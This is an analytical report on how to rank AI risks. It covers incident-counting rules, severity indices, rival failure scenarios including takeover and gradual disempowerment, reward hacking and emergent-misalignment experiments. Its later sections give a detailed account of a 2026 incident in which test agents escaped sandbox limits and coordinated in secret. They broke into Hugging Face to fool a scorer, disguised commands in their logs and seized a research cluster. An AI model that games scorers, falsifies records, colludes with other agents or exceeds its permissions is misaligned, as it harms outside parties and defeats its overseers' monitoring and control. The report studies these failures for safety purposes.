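The rules for counting incidents can hide the total harm done by many small incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats a continuous episode as one incident but counts the same harm by different actors separately. When in doubt, its researchers leave two reports separate, because a missed merge only creates a duplicate, while a wrong merge removes an incident from the count. This rule is sensible for a database, but anyone who grades the incidents one by one will rate each small theft as minor, even if the thefts add up to a large loss.

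Incident reports are an especially poor measure of environmental harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page on severity over time, only one incident has scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. The tracker would have almost no such entries even if AI did a lot of environmental damage, because the electricity that data centres use rarely causes an event that a journalist would report. Similarly, no single leaking refrigerator would have revealed the damage to the ozone layer.

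Banks and their regulators have partly solved this problem. The EU's rules for digital resilience in finance require firms to combine failures that share a root cause. Banks also expect a certain amount of fraud and raise an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues suggest the same approach for chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the share rose to 0.08%, about 70,000 more people would show these risk factors each week. A regulator with a tolerance of 0.075% would then get a report even if no single conversation had reached a threshold.

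The 500,000 figure includes everyone who shows signs of trouble, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and many would be unwell even if they didn't use it. A rise would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove harm. Setting a tolerance also makes the starting level look acceptable, as happened with damage to the Space Shuttle's O-rings. Gomez and colleagues warn that, without agreed definitions, each AI company will set its own baseline.

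### AI Harmonics

Researchers who don't trust numerical severity scores can try to rank harms from an order alone. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, which recorded the kind of harm and the group it affected. They put nine groups in order, from artists (1), through workers (5), users (6) and vulnerable groups (7), up to government (8) and the general public (9). For each kind of harm they plotted these ranks against the share of cases that affected each group, and used the area under the curve as the score, AIH. With *M* groups, the area works out to

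$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\text{average rank} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{M}$$

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, which means its victims had an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored 0.51.

The order accounts for who was harmed but not how badly, so an incident that kills a worker adds a 5 to the average, while a false rumour that misleads the general public adds a 9. Vei and colleagues say that their order is only an illustration and that users can choose another, but any order of groups would have this problem.

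They also say that the method makes no assumption about the distance between ranks, but averaging the ranks treats every step as equal. Bowles found the same mistake in the risk priority number. A harm split evenly between ranks 1 and 9 scores 5, lower than a harm that falls entirely on rank 6, even if harm at rank 9 is a hundred times worse than at any other rank.

Vei and colleagues tested the ranking by swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, and it hardly changed, but larger changes to the order of the groups do affect it. Political harm can score from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order, while financial harm never scores below 0.35, so some orders rank political harm below financial harm.

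In the 2026 follow-up, Giudici and colleagues used the tracker's own severity levels for 1,498 incidents, which fixes the problem of ranking victims. Malicious content now ranked first for direct harm, and physical harm ranked seventh out of ten. They then combined the direct, indirect and inferred ratings into a second index, in which environmental harm moved from last place to first, with a value of 0.461.

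The second index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels, regardless of which levels they fall in. It would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Environmental harm comes close to that value because the model rated it "negligible" almost every time. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, but still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention when regulators set priorities. A regulator who followed the index would start with environmental harm, the category in which the tracker has recorded the least harm.

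## Rival rankings of AI failures and the cases that bear on them

Researchers could agree on how severe each AI failure would be and still disagree about which to work on first, because they expect different things to go wrong. Some worry most that AI systems will seize power. Others worry most about a gradual loss of human influence, deliberate misuse, or ordinary mistakes by systems that people trust too much. The order affects how a budget is divided, and it also matters because a measure against one of these failures can make another more likely.

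### Losing control slowly or suddenly

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control of AI. The first arises because machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but much worse at helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants. As AI does more of society's work, companies and governments get better at reaching the measurable goals, which drift away from what people wanted. A police force, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. People could grow richer for years without agreeing that anything had gone wrong, and by the time they did, they might be unable to change course.

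The second scenario is more sudden. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems might seek influence for its own sake, and they would score well too, because doing good work is an effective way to gain influence. They would behave well until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once, and then stop. Christiano thought this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

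The best argument for ranking a system that pretends to be trustworthy as the first failure is that good test results would be weak evidence against it. Developers who reject every system that seems untrustworthy are left with those that seem trustworthy, including any that are pretending. But Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He also suggested that, because training changes a system gradually, the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it could fake it.

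Commenting on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman objected to the slow scenario. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that a takeover might follow the slow decline within about a year, but he focused on the decline because it was the last time anyone could act. Their disagreement was therefore more about which part to call the failure than about what would happen.

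*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, governments and companies have less reason to serve people. One reply is that people often keep their rights after they stop being useful, as retired people still vote and draw pensions. But retired people live in societies that depend on other people's work, so their position is weak evidence of what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

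### Deliberate misuse

A catastrophe through misuse needs only one person who wants it and has the means. If *n* people each have a chance *p* of causing one in a given year, independently, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1,000 people have access to a dangerous model and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it to cause harm, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. To keep that figure near 1%, each person's chance would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A safeguard that stops nearly everyone can therefore still be too weak if enough people have access to the model.

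*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* (2023) ranks several ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of 90% of people, according to how embarrassing it would be not to prevent them. Misuse comes first because AI companies already know about it and work on it. This differs from ranking by severity or likelihood, since an easy problem could come first even if it were the least likely to kill anyone. The misuse scenario requires that attackers gain more from scientific knowledge than defenders do, and that the knowledge an attacker could get is enough for a catastrophe. The author suspected that both were true but thought it harmful to explain why, so readers cannot check the reasons.

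Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they give the example of a phishing attacker who asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They recommend putting the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and screening of people who buy materials for biological weapons. They add that defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first.

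This argument is mostly about how to prevent misuse, and it leaves open how dangerous misuse is. It seems strongest for phishing, where a filter that misses one email can catch the next thousand. It is weaker for a pathogen, because a single order that gets past screening might be enough.

### Systems that do not work well enough

In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* (2023), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, argued that prominent warnings about AI had concentrated on the wrong failure. He was responding to a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and to a New York Times opinion piece. He distinguished between a technology that works as advertised and causes trouble when many people use it, and one that does not work as advertised but becomes part of important systems anyway.

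His example of the first kind is Apple's AirTags, which help people find their keys but which stalkers used to follow women. His examples of the second include Theranos, a company that sold blood tests that did not work, and automated welfare systems that made bad decisions from bad data. He thought the open letter had considered only the first kind. He agreed with its call for a pause, but wanted people to use the time to find out what the technology could not do. He also wanted independent audits and industry standards, which do little to prevent harm from a system that works too well.

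Medicine provides a clearer case than any of Karpf's. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This predicted sepsis very well in the test data, but it was useless to a doctor who did not yet know that the patient had sepsis.

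In 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard. Two agents that each complete 90% of their tasks can differ in how far users can rely on them. If one always fails at the same kind of task, its users can learn to do that part themselves. If the other fails at random, it has only about a 35% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

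The case for ranking ordinary error first is that it already harms people, so the argument needs no assumptions about future systems. The main objection is that Karpf's argument depended on AI staying limited. He wrote that artificial general intelligence was not close, and part of his evidence was that Google's Bard chatbot invented a book when he asked about his own. AI systems have since become far more capable, which weakens the case for ignoring what could happen if they work too well. Ordinary error remains a problem, though, because people give more capable systems more important work.

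### Speculative risks and conflicting remedies

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. They use "speculative" to mean that nobody knows whether the risk is zero, and that research could settle the question. They compare the risk to that from asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because much of the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet.

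The distinction is useful for deciding what research to do, but it does not show how high a speculative risk should rank. Suppose that someone gives misalignment a 2% chance of being a real danger, and thinks that there would then be a 10% chance of it killing everyone. The expected deaths are

$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times 8 \text{ billion} = 16 \text{ million}$$

which would put it above most risks that nobody disputes. Both probabilities are made up, and Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say that this is the trouble with such calculations. But the astronomers did not put YR4 at the bottom of their list while they waited for better measurements.

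Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a low rank because they expect companies to notice a badly behaved system long before giving it any power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Christiano's second scenario directly counters this argument, because a system seeking influence would pass these tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that better detection can solve. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether developers' ability to detect deception will improve faster than the systems' ability to deceive.

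Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. They point out that the remedies conflict. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies might help to contain a dangerous system, but it would concentrate power. Releasing models openly would spread power but could also release a system that nobody can control. A compromise might neither contain dangerous systems nor spread power. They instead recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with whatever happens.

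*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't make the essay wrong. Evidence about how AI systems come to misbehave is more useful, and some of the best comes from a failure that looks trivial.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The usual example is from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points.

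Reward hacking in a language model often involves programming tasks. The developers run tests on the model's code and reward the model if the tests pass. The model can pass by writing code that works, but it may also pass by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers, or by stopping the program before the tests run.

Training can quickly turn a rare hack into a habit. Suppose that *h* is the share of attempts in which the model hacks, that hacks earn an average reward of *r*ₕ and honest attempts earn *r*ₒ. If training made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share after one round would be

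$$h' = \frac{h\,r_h}{h\,r_h + (1-h)\,r_o}$$

If a hack always works and an honest attempt works one time in five, hacks that start as 1% of attempts grow to 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86% over four rounds of training. Real training is more complicated, but the direction is the same. The danger is greatest when the task is impossible, because honest attempts always fail and training rewards only the hacks.

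An analyst would probably rate a single hack as marginal, because the developers get a program that does not work, or a misleading test score, and have to fix the test. Two experiments in 2025 suggested that training a model on this limited kind of bad behaviour could also change how it behaves elsewhere.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice.

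| What the model was trained on | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| No extra training | None |
| Code without security flaws | Almost none |
| Code with flaws that the assistant hid | About 20% |
| Code with flaws that the user had asked for, to teach a security class | Almost none |

The last row shows that the flawed code alone did not cause the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant secretly harmed the user, but not from examples in which the assistant did what the user asked. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, and it was only about 6% on a larger set that the researchers had written in advance.

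Nobody would deliberately train a commercial model on thousands of hidden security flaws, but a company might accidentally reward a model for cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied that possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing some ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew were vulnerable to those methods.

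At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to do worse on tests of other misbehaviour, which the training had not rewarded. When researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning described hiding its real aims behind a friendly answer. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

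The researchers prevented most of this by adding a line to the training instructions that told the model hacking was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic calls this technique inoculation prompting. It works like the DC-10's floor vents, which reduced the damage from an open door without making the door less likely to open.

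The result resembles the last row of Betley and colleagues' table, because in both cases the model did the same thing with permission and learned much less from it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested another way to achieve this by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model was then given 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that a correct program could not pass. The documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment, so the effect of permission seems to depend on how developers give it.

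These experiments are good evidence that a fault with minor direct effects can cause a worse one. In this report's terms, the sabotage was a consequential failure. An analyst who gives reward hacking its own row on a worksheet should include both the bad test score and the effect on the model's later behaviour. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Anthropic's researchers chose tasks they knew a model could cheat on and told the model how to cheat. The sabotage also took place in tests and harmed nobody.

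### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that were trying to cheat on a test harmed an outside company. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. An agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found flaws in shared software that let them get around restrictions on leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

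Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

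According to the first accounts, including one in Fortune (2026) in July, the agents had searched Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass the test. The investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag.

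OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI puts more emphasis on looking up answers in its account, but agrees that many agents kept going because of what they thought the scorer would do.

Mistakes in the benchmark left many of the agents with impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It says that training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar methods in the test.

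Someone who considered each step separately might have ranked most of them low. The ranks below are illustrative.

| Step | Rank on its own | How it may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Some test tasks have no solution | Minor: the scores are slightly wrong | Agents that did not give up had only cheating left to try |
| Training rewards some cheating | Marginal: developers have to fix the tasks | The model became more likely to cheat elsewhere |
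| Agents leave notes for one another | Minor: clutter in a shared service | Hundreds of agents could combine their work |
| Nobody monitors the agents' reasoning during these tests | None unless something else goes wrong | The attack continued for days |
| Agents break into another company | Critical | |

The Department of Defense's rule about safety devices also applies to the fourth row. Under that rule, the analyst must assume that the conditions a device guards against are present. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and most internal programming work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product.

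### How the agents behaved

Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined in. A few refused, and some took steps to stop others from copying private data.

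Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. Others tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined contained commands an agent had disguised. These were small tests, and the agents that explained themselves said they meant to fool the automatic scorer. The same methods would have misled a person reading the records.

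The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free access to its models. Because the records were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them, a method they call often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explanation. The main facts are probably sound, because the two reports agree on most of them, but the percentages are less certain.

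### What followed

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Other agents meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it publicly admitted its part two days later. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

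Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or not acted on several earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by agents brought down the shared service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests. The people who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board.

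OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring in all training and testing where its stronger models use tools. It is also changing what it rewards, so that a model can score well by reporting that a task is broken or by stopping safely. That change addresses the faults in the first two rows of the table, which had seemed the least important. When OpenAI reported on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

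### Rival readings of the breach

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, in her personal view, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. Those hacks had typically involved one agent changing a test, whereas in this incident hundreds of agents worked together for days, hiding evidence and making sacrifices for one another. She thought another increase of that size might lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and gradually take control of the company's work. She expected agents to be able to set up such an operation within six months, and feared that they would hide it better.

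Her comparison with earlier hacks is persuasive, but the 50% figure describes a feeling. Nobody knows how far this incident was from a takeover, or whether the remaining steps are harder than the ones the agents had already taken. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out in *On the Loose* (2026) that the agents did not take one of those steps, which is copying themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore still stop them by shutting down its own computers.

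Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks talk of rogue machines distracts from the company's mistakes. In the AI Now Institute interview *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she said that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, and that it suits OpenAI to describe its models as having intentions. OpenAI's report supports her first point, since the company admits leaving out safeguards it already had. But weak safeguards only explain why nobody stopped the agents, not why they attacked Hugging Face. Engineers have reason to fix both the safeguards and the agents' behavior, just as they had reason to fix both the door and the floor of the DC-10.

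The same think tank published another commentary, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), whose title refers to Perrow's theory. The incident partly fits the theory, because broken tasks, a shared service and agents that copied one another combined in a way that OpenAI had not foreseen. But it was not clearly a system accident in Perrow's sense, because OpenAI's staff had already seen the first steps in May.

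The breach fits poorly with most of the rival rankings. Narayanan and Kapoor expected systems that take their instructions too literally to fail in early tests. This one did, and OpenAI shut it down. But they also expected agents trained to pursue a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous, and these agents did serious damage while gaining no points. They had also argued that risks arise mainly from how people use AI, not from its development, but this harm came before any release.

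This case also shows both of the kinds of failure that Karpf distinguishes, because the agents worked far better than expected as attackers and failed at the task they had been given. It fits both of Christiano's scenarios too, and he had written that there was no clean line between them. The agents pursued a measurable goal, as in his first scenario, and collected access and passwords to do it, as in his second. No person ordered the attack, but OpenAI warns that people may soon misuse models of similar ability to carry out attacks deliberately.

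### Why one breach gives no rate

The breach proves that a broken test can lead to an attack on another company outside an experiment, but it cannot show how often this happens. If such breaches occur at random, exactly one in a year is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from one in 40 years to more than five a year. The involvement of 700 agents does not narrow this range, because they influenced one another and cannot count as 700 separate failures.

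The count depends on the definition, as it did for the bridges. Including the OpenAI agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal a month earlier would bring the count to at least two. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

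METR wants outside researchers to investigate such questions after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company. To estimate how often breaches occur, they would also need to know how many tests of this kind AI companies had run without one, and how closely anyone had monitored those tests.
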